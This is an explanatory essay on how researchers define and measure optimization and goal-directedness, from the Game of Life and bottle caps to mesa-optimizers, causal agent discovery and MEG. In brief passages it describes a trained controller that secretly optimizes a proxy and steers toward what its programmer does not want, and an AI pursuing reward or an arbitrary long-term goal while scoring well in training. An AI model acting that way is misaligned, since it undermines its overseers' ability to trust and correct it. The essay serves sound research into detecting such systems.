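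In this definition, the disturbances are already on the grid when the game begins. A glider that will hit the pattern after fifty steps is part of the context, so no outside intervention is needed. This makes the test simpler, although Krakovna and Kumar think some outside interventions probably have no equivalent on the grid. The definition also requires the grid to be in the target set at least once, but not to stay there. Krakovna and Kumar therefore distinguish achieving a target from fixing it, which means staying in the target set from some step onward.

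Similarly, a pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change makes it robust for that goal within a set of contexts that is the same for every goal. For example, rotating a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing gliders, sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid.

The definitions suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A pattern that works as a computer can get a new target from a small change to its input, but a stray glider might cause the same change. Krakovna and Kumar raise this trade-off as a possibility but don't prove that it must exist.

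Like Flint, they don't settle on a way to measure the size of a target set. They consider the number of grids in the set, the number of live cells in each grid, the area those cells cover, and the length of the shortest program that describes the set. Without a limit on size, everything meets the definition, because a target set that includes every starting grid is reached immediately.

The problem affected one of their own examples. They first counted the empty grid as an optimizing system, since a few scattered cells added to it will die and leave it empty again. They later withdrew the example after noticing that every finite pattern also survives when such cells are added to the empty space around it. A reader suggested treating the pattern and the distant cells as two independent systems as long as they never affect each other, but this requires drawing another boundary.

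### Earlier versions of the test

Scientists and philosophers proposed similar tests for purpose long before Flint. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified an object's behavior by its observable relation to the surroundings, without examining the object's internal structure. They called active behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, where the object has a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this description, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition. A gun doesn't either, because people can also fire it at random.

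Rosenblueth and colleagues explained such behavior by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. The square-root program works the same way, since the slope determines which direction it moves and how far. They also described how feedback can fail. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing back and forth more and more widely. The estimates 4, −10 and 235 show the same failure.

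Their classification differs from Flint's in two cases. They would call a ball rolling into a valley passive, and therefore not purposeful, because it doesn't supply the energy for its own movement. They would still call a snake purposeful when it strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim, although a disturbance during the strike would make it miss.

Others added conditions to such descriptions. In *Analytical biology* (Sommerhoff, 1950), the British theorist Gerd Sommerhoff asked whether an organism in different circumstances would have changed its response in just the way needed to reach the same goal. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, discussed two signs of goal-directed behavior in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence means that it makes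 up for disturbances along the way. Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence to his requirement of recovery.

Nagel also called it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, in a passage that the philosopher Patrick Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Nagel suggested that the same system might often be classified either way, depending on the observer's perspective and assumptions. The billiard table is such a case, since it fails the test when the target is one particular arrangement of the balls but passes when the target is any arrangement at rest.

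## Deciding which part of a system is the optimizer

Observing that a system recovers from many disturbances may not be enough to tell which part is responsible. In Flint's sealed chamber, the builders replace a missing wall, but they would stop work without the food, the lights or the blueprint. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), argues that definitions by effect often identify the wrong part as the optimizer.

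Filan, an AI safety researcher, would like people to be able to tell from a program's code whether it optimizes before anyone runs it. Suppose a programmer uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it earns more reward, to produce a machine's controller. Without her knowledge, the controller itself searches for actions that score well on a measure that has so far risen and fallen with the reward. In use, it may steer toward something she does not want.

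### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's argument applies to any definition by effect, including Yudkowsky's, whether the baseline is the system's absence or random behavior. His example, which he credits to Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. If an open bottle has one chance in 1,000 of still being full after a year, a full bottle with a cap on scores about ten bits. But Filan argues that the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizer is whoever designed it to keep water in.

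Filan suggested that Yudkowsky could reply that the cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan was uncomfortable with this reply because he thinks a program should still count as an optimizer even if it falls short of the best result in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code.

Filan's other example is his own liver, which is too complicated for the same reply to work. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. If the rest of his body stays the same, it is also hard to imagine anything his liver could do to make the balance much higher. A definition by effect therefore seems to make the liver an excellent optimizer of his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more correct to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion. Its link to his income comes from evolution,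 which produced bodies that work well enough to reproduce and therefore well enough to hold a job.

One reader noted that optimizers produced both the cap and the liver, and suggested calling such things "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that the same wording would put natural selection downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection. Another suggestion was to look at intermediate steps. The liver affects the bank balance only through health, so it is better described as optimizing health. But it affects health only through particular chemicals, and applying the rule repeatedly leaves only a list of the liver's physical effects. The observer has to stop at a description short enough to be useful, which may be more detailed for a doctor than for a patient.

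Filan later found a case where the definition fails in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go and choosing his moves carefully. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he disappears or starts to play badly. Suppose Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, and a win scores only about 0.01 bits against the 99% baseline, even though he is clearly trying to win.

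A reader answered that if Filan's goal is for his side to win, he optimizes badly by not giving Shin his seat, but he may be optimizing well for a different goal, such as winning by himself. This answer works for a player who knows Shin is there, but the reader admitted that it is hard to extend to one who is mistaken about his situation, as Filan is in the example.

### Flint's replies

*The ground of optimization* answers both of Filan's original examples. For the bottle, the target set is every arrangement with the water inside. The basin of attraction is the same set, because a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. The target set is therefore no smaller than the basin, so the bottle fails the test for the same reason as a rock on a beach, which just stays in one piece. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent cap, with arms and a small factory, that would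 put itself back on whenever somebody removed it, and that cap would pass the test.

The reply works for the target Flint chose, but the result changes with a different target. Suppose a bottle is half full of water and the target is "all the water in the lower half". If somebody shakes the closed bottle and puts it down, the water settles back. Without the cap, much of it would spill. With this target, the closed bottle is an optimizing system in the same simple sense as the ball in the valley, and the cap is one of the parts it needs. Flint's test doesn't make the cap itself an optimizer, but only because it never identifies any part of a system as the optimizer.

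In Flint's account of the liver example, the optimizing system is the person together with the economy, since a person who wants money can get around many obstacles. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what moves a car. He advises dropping the concept of an optimizer and asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system.

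Flint finds no separate optimizer in a tree for the same reason. Natural selection shaped the tree's ancestors, but it does not drive the growth of the single tree in the sealed region, and the tree's DNA can't build anything without the rest of the cell.

Flint's answer avoids the absurd claim about the liver, but it does not help Filan's programmer, who needs to know whether the controller or only the training procedure is optimizing. Asking which part of a system is the optimizer is also not always a mistake, because Flint himself says that when a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object.

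In *The optimization toolbox*, Altair considers locating the optimizer in a pattern on a grid by damaging one part at a time. The observer changes some of the pixels, runs the grid again, and locates the optimizer in the pixels whose alteration destroys the optimization. Some optimizers have no location by this method. Living things would eventually refill any one square mile of the Earth's surface if it were destroyed, so Altair calls evolution a non-localized optimizer. He also notes that the method can pick out parts that are necessary for the optimization but are not the optimizer, such as the liver.

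### Searching inside for the best option

Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer this way, as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents.

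The cap runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, however well it holds the water. Hubinger and colleagues say that it has *been optimized* by a person who searched through possible designs. They treat most neural networks that classify images the same way. The learning algorithm searches the network's possible settings for ones that produce few errors, while the finished network generally just computes an answer. If a learning algorithm produces a network that runs its own search, they call the algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

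They also use Yudkowsky's bits to consider which of the two will do the work. Let P be the bits of optimization available to the base optimizer, N the number of different situations the network has to handle, and x the bits that the network contributes by its own search in each situation. Building a network that can search this well costs the base optimizer f(x) bits. If every situation needs its own policy, the base optimizer has to divide the remaining bits among them, so each situation receives

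(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes ten bits to build, so that f(x) = 10x. With five situations, a network that doesn't search gets 200 bits in each, while one with the maximum of 100 bits of search gets 100. With 100 situations, the network without search gets ten bits in each and the one with search gets 100. In this example, search is worthwhile when there are more than ten situations. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why they expected varied environments to favor networks that search. A game like tic-tac-toe doesn't require search because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

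The definition may leave out too much. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants do not try to achieve anything, because they only follow rules that evolution selected. By the same standard, Kennaway's simulated robot, which finds food without planning, is not an optimizer either. Natural selection is harder to classify, because Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a base optimizer that produced human brains, although nothing in nature explicitly represents an organism's fitness. They offer the comparison as an analogy that would fail under close scrutiny.

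They also admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push the world in a consistent and unsafe direction, which is their main worry. A powerful system that steers without searching could be just as dangerous.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can produce any candidate in its search space, evaluate it, and then try another. Only its final choice matters. A control process gets a single attempt, and everything it does along the way affects the result and the options that remain.

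His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and can change direction, but it follows only one path. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that takes up his distinction, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back. The owner could find the target by visiting one place after another, and would lose only time on a wrong guess.

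| System | What it does | Demski's kind | Internal search for a stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Measures one room and corrects its temperature | Control | No |
| Guided missile | Follows one path and corrects its course | Control | Probably not, if it calculates its course by formula |
| Natural selection | Tests many organisms by whether they reproduce | Selection | No stated objective |
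| Gradient descent | Tests one set of numbers and adjusts it, many times over | Selection | Yes |
| Chess program | Compares many moves, then plays one | Both | Yes |

The chess program combines the two kinds. Each real move is final, so the program as a whole is a controller. Before each move, it examines thousands of possible moves and their consequences, which is selection. Its success at selection depends on how good its choice is according to its own model, so a program with a faulty model can select well and still fail as a controller, which is judged by what happens in the actual game.

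The distinction also explains why some baselines are easier to choose than others. The rater who kept the best of sixteen answers had all sixteen, and could compare the chosen one with an answer picked at random. The missile takes only one path, so an observer who wants to score it has to imagine the others and decide how likely each one was.

Demski tries several ways to draw an exact boundary between selection and control, and each has exceptions. Perfect feedback doesn't separate the two, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and gradient descent, which is selection, often works from noisy estimates. Whether one choice affects the next doesn't separate them either. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed odds can try any of them at any time, but he is controlling rather than selecting because every pull costs real money.

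The definition Demski likes best is that selection happens offline, where only the end result counts, and control happens online, where every result counts. Gradient descent fits this well. When it trains a neural network in a laboratory, it doesn't matter if the network performs badly for the first million steps. On a live website the mistakes would matter, since training can make a network much worse before it gets better. Natural selection fits badly, because Demski is sure that it is a selection process, yet it tests every organism in the real world. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two classes of system, and says that he is still somewhat confused.

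Even without an exact boundary, the distinction shows what the search definition misses. Demski describes a plant as a very complicated thermostat. The plant has no written-down target, but it reaches complicated goals in complicated surroundings. He thinks someone could invent a measure of "control power" that rates a thermostat high and a bottle cap very low, even if neither searches.

One proposal applies to causal networks, which are diagrams of what influences what. The observer changes something outside the component being tested and records how far the target moves, once with the component free to respond and once with it held fixed. The component's score is the negative base-two logarithm of the first movement divided by the second. Suppose the weather turns eight degrees colder. The room cools by one degree if the thermostat can adjust the heater, and by eight if the heater stays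 at its old setting. The ratio is 1/8, so the thermostat scores three bits. A bottle cap doesn't respond when somebody shakes the bottle, so holding it fixed changes nothing. The ratio is 1 and the cap scores zero.

This deals with the cap but not with the liver. After a party, the liver clears the alcohol from its owner's blood, which reduces the party's effect on his work the next day, so it would get a positive score for stabilizing his income.

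### Changing what the actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a test that can separate a system's goal from its side effects. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a company that wants profit would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

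Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. There is cheese in the right-hand square nine times in ten, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The basic causal diagram has three variables:

choice → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues then add a "mechanism" for each variable, which is the rule that determines its value. These are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping, and the chance of finding cheese on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and sees whether its decision rule changes too. The best choice depends on both of the other mechanisms:

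| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch sides if the cheese usually moves to the left, or if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up opposite to where it meant to go. The experimenter therefore draws two more arrows:

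chance of slipping → decision rule

location of the cheese → decision rule

These arrows show that the choice is a decision, but not whether the mouse cares about the cheese or its own position. To find out, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, for example by giving the mouse cheese at random. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The mouse's response to the location of the cheese doesn't depend on anything further along the causal chain, so the cheese is the goal. This response disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes.

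The same test applies to the bottle cap. Suppose somebody alters the bottle so that tightening the cap opens a hole in the bottom. A person who wanted to keep the water would loosen the cap, but the cap stays where it is. No arrow therefore leads to the rule for its position, and it counts as an ordinary object like the rock.

The liver fails the test as an optimizer of income for a similar reason. It would go on working as before if its owner's employer started paying a large bonus for ill health. Filan at the Go board passes, although Shin is behind him, because he would play differently if he were told that the winner was now the player with less territory. The test gives the intuitive answer in all three cases because it changes the effects of the actions instead of removing the system.

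### Counting the designer

Whether a system counts as an optimizer can depend on whether the observer includes its maker. A bottle manufacturer who learned about the hole would redesign the cap, so the manufacturer and the cap together count as an optimizer. Kenton and colleagues make the same argument about a thermostat. If the heater were changed to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

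Most programs trained by reinforcement learning have a fixed rule for choosing actions once training ends, so they will not adapt if their actions begin to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different rule if the actions had had different effects during training. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

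*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, ignores how a machine came about. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions without seeing the whole situation. The method looks for a POMDP that the machine could consistently be described as solving. Even a machine with no outputs can have such a description, in which its "actions" affect only an imagined world. The method can therefore identify something that looks like an agent from the inside without showing that it influences its surroundings.

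The important case for Filan's programmer is a frozen controller that searches. Hubinger and colleagues would call it an optimizer because it searches. Under the causal test, the answer depends on how the controller could learn that its actions have new effects. Suppose a chess program stores the rules in a separate file, and the game changes so that checkmate loses. With the old file, the program still plays for checkmate. With a corrected file, its search immediately finds different moves. An observer will call the program an agent if they regard the new file as information, but not if they regard it as a redesign. The same question applies to a trained network that can read a description of its situation, since it may act differently without further training.

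### Choosing what to put in the diagram

The causal test avoids much of Demski's objection to imagining the agent's absence, because the observer does not need to know in advance which part is the agent. But the result still depends on which variables the observer includes. In the mouse example, the test would identify the mouse's position as its goal if the diagram omitted the cheese, and as a decision if the diagram omitted the mouse's choice.

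Which part counts as the optimizer also depends on how detailed the diagram of the system is. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed diagram, Kenton and colleagues find two agents. The actor's goal is to pick whatever the critic rates highest, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates, so neither has the goal of obtaining reward. In a coarser diagram that omits the critic's estimates, there is one agent, and its goal is reward. Both diagrams are correct, but an engineer who modeled only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward.

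Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals if certain assumptions hold. One is that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, which real animals and programs often fail to do. The procedure also assumes that separate agents have different goals, so it merges a person and a robot assistant into one agent when they have exactly the same goal, even though they are easy to tell apart by looking. The experimenter must also be able to set every mechanism in the diagram, which is much easier in a simulation than in a living body or an economy.

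In a large neural network, the observer also has no ready list of meaningful parts. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers would struggle to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because they could not interpret its workings well and had no precise general definition to check it against. In a later review of his own post, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about a system, but he knew of no definition that would let anyone identify it from the mechanism. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from a group working on the theory of agents, also says the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

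Another approach is to infer from the training process what it is likely to have produced. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, treats reinforcement learning as selection among patterns of thought inside an AI, including its motivations. Different people have predicted that a powerful AI will pursue reward for its own sake, follow a mixture of habits that depend on the situation, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research points out that each of these could lead to behavior that scores well in training. Knowing that training selected a network for its results is therefore not enough to tell whether it contains an optimizer, or what that optimizer would pursue.

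## Inferring what a system is optimizing for

To infer a goal from behavior, an observer needs a reason to prefer some goals to others, because for any outcome there is a goal that ranks it first. For example, a stranger who sees a car stop at the airport might conclude that the driver wanted to go there, but the stranger could draw the same kind of conclusion wherever the car stopped.

### Every behavior is the best one for some goal

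Let x be whatever the system did, and let u be this utility function:

u(x) = 1, and u(y) = 0 for every y other than x

Then u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y, so the system did the best thing possible according to u.

The proof applies to a rock as well as to a chess player. The x can be a final outcome, a path, or a complete rule for responding to events. If a system acts at random, a function that gives every action the same utility fits its behavior, because every action then maximizes that function.

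The function u also gives any result x the highest score that any ordering could give it. A result's score is −log₂ of the total baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good. Those outcomes always include x itself, and under u they include nothing else, so the score is −log₂ p(x). A panel with five particular switches on scored 0.68 bits when having more switches on was better, but it scores ten bits under an ordering that ranks exactly that setting first.

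According to *Defining optimization*, a good definition has to resolve this problem, but it doesn't seriously challenge existing definitions. I think that is right, because u only restates the behavior. Someone who learns that the driver wanted to stop exactly where he stopped today still can't predict where he will stop tomorrow.

### Paying for the goal in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky compares inferring a system's goal to minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor. Under this principle, the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest message, counting both the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained. An observer may therefore ascribe a goal to a system only if stating the goal and the system's power shortens the description of what the system does by more than the length of that statement.

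Suppose a warehouse has 1,024 shelves, with one box on each. Workers rearrange the boxes every night, and a robot stops at one shelf every day. Two people know where the boxes are each day, and one has to tell the other where the robot stopped on each of 20 days. Naming one of 1,024 shelves takes ten bits, so listing all 20 stops takes 200 bits.

Now suppose the robot always stops at the heaviest box, and that it takes 30 bits to state this goal and how reliably the robot achieves it, though the real figure depends on the language. The receiver can then work out all 20 shelves, so the message saves 170 bits. The trivial goal, "stop at these 20 shelves in this order", takes at least 200 bits to state and saves nothing. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. A mind may have wanted that string, but saying so takes as many bits as listing the flips.

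It matters that the goal picks out a different shelf each day, because if the robot always stopped at shelf 517, the sender could say so in just over ten bits without mentioning a goal.

The robot can also be less than perfect. If it always stops at one of the four heaviest boxes, the sender needs two more bits a day to say which one:

| Where the robot stops each day | Extra bits per day | Total message | Saving over the list |
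|---|---|---|---|
| The heaviest box | 0 | 30 | 170 |
| One of the four heaviest | 2 | 70 | 130 |
| Somewhere in the heaviest quarter | 8 | 190 | 10 |
| Somewhere in the heaviest half | 9 | 210 | −10 |

The last robot has done something that would happen by chance only about once in a million times, but ascribing the goal to it is not worthwhile. It would become worthwhile after 30 days.

This strictness is needed because there are about a billion possible 30-bit statements. If the robot stopped at random, any one goal that names a single shelf per day would have about a one in a billion (2^-30) chance of fitting the first three days, so an observer who searched through a billion such goals could expect to find about one that fitted by luck. The evidence from those days therefore only offsets the 30 bits needed to state the goal, and the 170 bits of savings come from the other 17 days, which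 test it. Yudkowsky describes the same accounting when an observer doesn't know the goal in advance. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the system's power, and what is left over is an "epistemic profit".

The criterion fails if the language is badly chosen. In a language with no word for weight, stating the robot's goal might take 250 bits, and the observer would reject a goal that predicts every stop. An observer who invents a one-bit word for the 20 shelves after seeing them could make the trivial goal short enough to seem like a good explanation. The observer therefore has to choose a language before watching the robot. Description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, so the choice matters less with more days of observation, but 20 days may be too few.

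A short statement can also be wrong. If the heaviest box was also the most expensive on all 20 days, both goals predict the same stops, and the criterion favors whichever takes fewer bits to state. The two goals predict different stops only on a day when the heaviest box and the most expensive box are on different shelves.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, subtracts the cost of the goal from the power shown. Her definition applies to a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. Let C be the length of the shortest description of something, U a utility function, ζ a set of beliefs about the environment, and ζ₀ a fixed reference set of beliefs. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ:

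every policy that does at least as well as π has C ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here D is the KL divergence, which is larger for more unusual beliefs. Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 200 bits to describe, the goal takes 30 bits, and D is 20 bits. Then g for that goal is 200 − 30 − 20 = 150 bits. Under the trivial goal of doing exactly what π does, stating the goal takes about as many bits as describing π, so g is at most about zero. A policy of always turning left can't have a high g either, since it takes only a few bits to describe and stating any goal would take at least about as many.

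If the goal and beliefs are fixed, Kosoy's measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and a baseline that halves a policy's weight for each extra bit in its description. Under her definition, g is infinite when no machine with a finite number of internal states can match the policy's expected utility.

### Agents against devices

The message-length criterion compares a goal with a plain list. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a more serious rival. They describe a system either as a device, which is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses actions to serve a goal. The observer gives each class a prior probability of 1/2 and applies Bayes's rule:

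probability of an agent = A / (A + B)

A is the probability of the observed actions under the agent class, and B is their probability under the device class. Each is a weighted average over all the hypotheses in its class.

One informal example is a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent requires only the statement that its goal is to win at Go. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

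Orseau and colleagues ran experiments in which they moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of square and four moves give 24 situations, so there are 4^24 possible fixed rules. Devices may also act unreliably. The agent class has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. An agent usually takes a best step toward its balloon but errs at some unknown rate, and the calculation averages over all possible rates.

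The table gives the number of bits each class needs to describe a path, which I converted from the paper's natural logarithms. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favor of the class that needs fewer bits.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
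| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favors the hypothesis that the triangle is an agent by about 940 to 1. The trip to the blue balloon took nearly twice as many steps as needed, but it also favors that hypothesis because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions.

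Several of these verdicts depend on which hypotheses Orseau and colleagues included. The path that changes balloons counts as an agent's only because they allowed agents to switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent class needs 132.9 bits, and the path is classified as a device's. The four goals do not include avoiding walls, so the triangle that turned at walls could not be identified as having that goal, even if it looked as if it did.

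For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability of a device. But treating all four moves as equally likely would take two bits a step, or 200 bits in total, which is fewer than either class needs. The 92% means only that the device class fit the path slightly less badly than the agent class. An observer who looked only at the final probability would miss this.

The priors can also cause problems. For a fully general version, Orseau and colleagues consider all computable devices and halve a device's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. One such device is a general planner with the goal written into its program, so if the prior doesn't penalize computing time, the agent class can never outscore the device class by more than about the planner's length in bits. Kosoy's g has a similar limit if her C ignores computing time, since a short planner with the right goal and beliefs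 could match a complicated policy.

One remedy is the "speed prior", which also penalizes programs for running slowly. This creates the opposite problem, because the method penalizes devices for the time they spend planning but doesn't penalize agents for it, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of an agent's goal twice, which would give a 30-bit goal a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰ instead of 2⁻³⁰. They offer doubling as an example of a correction, and a different factor would move the line between agents and devices.

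### Oesterheld's proposal

The triangle had clearly marked inputs and outputs, but most physical systems don't. In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on decision theory and AI, proposed applying Bayes's rule to patterns in cellular automata, which are grid worlds like the Game of Life. The probability of a goal given a pattern is then proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of finding that pattern if something had that goal.

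The second factor is the difficult one because it requires a theory of what a thing with a given goal would look like or do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Oesterheld does not consider specific models of behavior. Without such a model, the observer could set this factor almost freely and make nearly any goal seem the most probable.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

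MacDermott and colleagues supply a model of behavior that covers every level of skill. They base it on the intentional stance, the idea that ascribing a goal is justified when it helps to predict a system. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how much better a goal predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does:

1. Choose a utility function and find every level of expected utility that the system could achieve.
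2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and its skill.
3. Of these policies, keep the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of a policy that chooses every option with equal probability.

If m(d) is the probability that a predicting policy m gives to the decision d that the system took, then:

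MEG = max over m of the average sum, over all decisions, of log₂( m(d) × number of options )

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores one bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, since its moves can be predicted just as well by assuming it avoids the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would mark such cases.

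For a single decision, the predicting policies have the same form as the Boltzmann optimizer, with a skill parameter β in place of its power k. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so the arbitrary unit of utility doesn't affect the prediction.

The algorithm searches for the best β by comparing average utilities. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The real mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, so it averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With β at 0, the model mouse moves at random and averages 0, so the algorithm raises β in proportion to the difference. With a step size of 1, β goes from 0 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and approaches 0.69, where the model mouse also averages 0.6. For a series of decisions, the algorithm first works backward from the last decision to find the best response at each earlier point. The search has only one peak, so it can't get stuck on a lower one.

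If the utility function is unknown, the observer specifies a class of candidates and takes the highest MEG that any of them achieves. If utility depends only on the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust it together with β. This search can get stuck below the maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

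Both versions were tested in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along its top row and wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the edge. The first experiment gradually raised the share of random actions in a good policy from 10% to 90%, and both scores fell toward zero.

In the second, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and used the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares and the network found a narrower goal that rewarded only those. An observer who took the best-scoring goal to be the agent's would have inferred a goal narrower than the true one.

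MEG does not penalize complicated goals. It avoids the triviality problem by limiting what the goal can depend on, for example to positions on the grid rather than the agent's own moves. If the utility function can depend on the moves, and the class of functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text.

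Leaving out a variable causes the opposite error, because a system may score close to zero if the observer didn't include what it is optimizing for. An observer also can't tell from a high score whether a variable is the system's goal or only a means to it. If a mouse's moves affect its meals only through its position, MEG will be at least as high for position as for meals. An observer would need to change what the moves lead to, as Kenton and colleagues do, to tell which one the mouse cares about.

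### Whether goals are there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so every path is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. MEG gives every mouse there a score of zero, but they reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that grid, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed.

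This objection isn't very damaging if MEG measures evidence, as its inventors suggest. An empty grid gives no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so zero bits is the right figure.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just not to be hungry. An experimenter can distinguish between two of these goals by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but a more specific goal will always fit every trial so far. Adding a second mouse makes inference harder if each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The observer then has to model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

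Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their own probability subjective. But a good fit can still be informative. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals and their costs will calculate the same number of bits for the warehouse robot, and that number can fall for both of them if the robot goes to the wrong shelf tomorrow.

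### Tests on language models

Language models make one part of the problem easier, because an experimenter can state a goal in the prompt and see how well the model pursues it. But a poor result may reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with this ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

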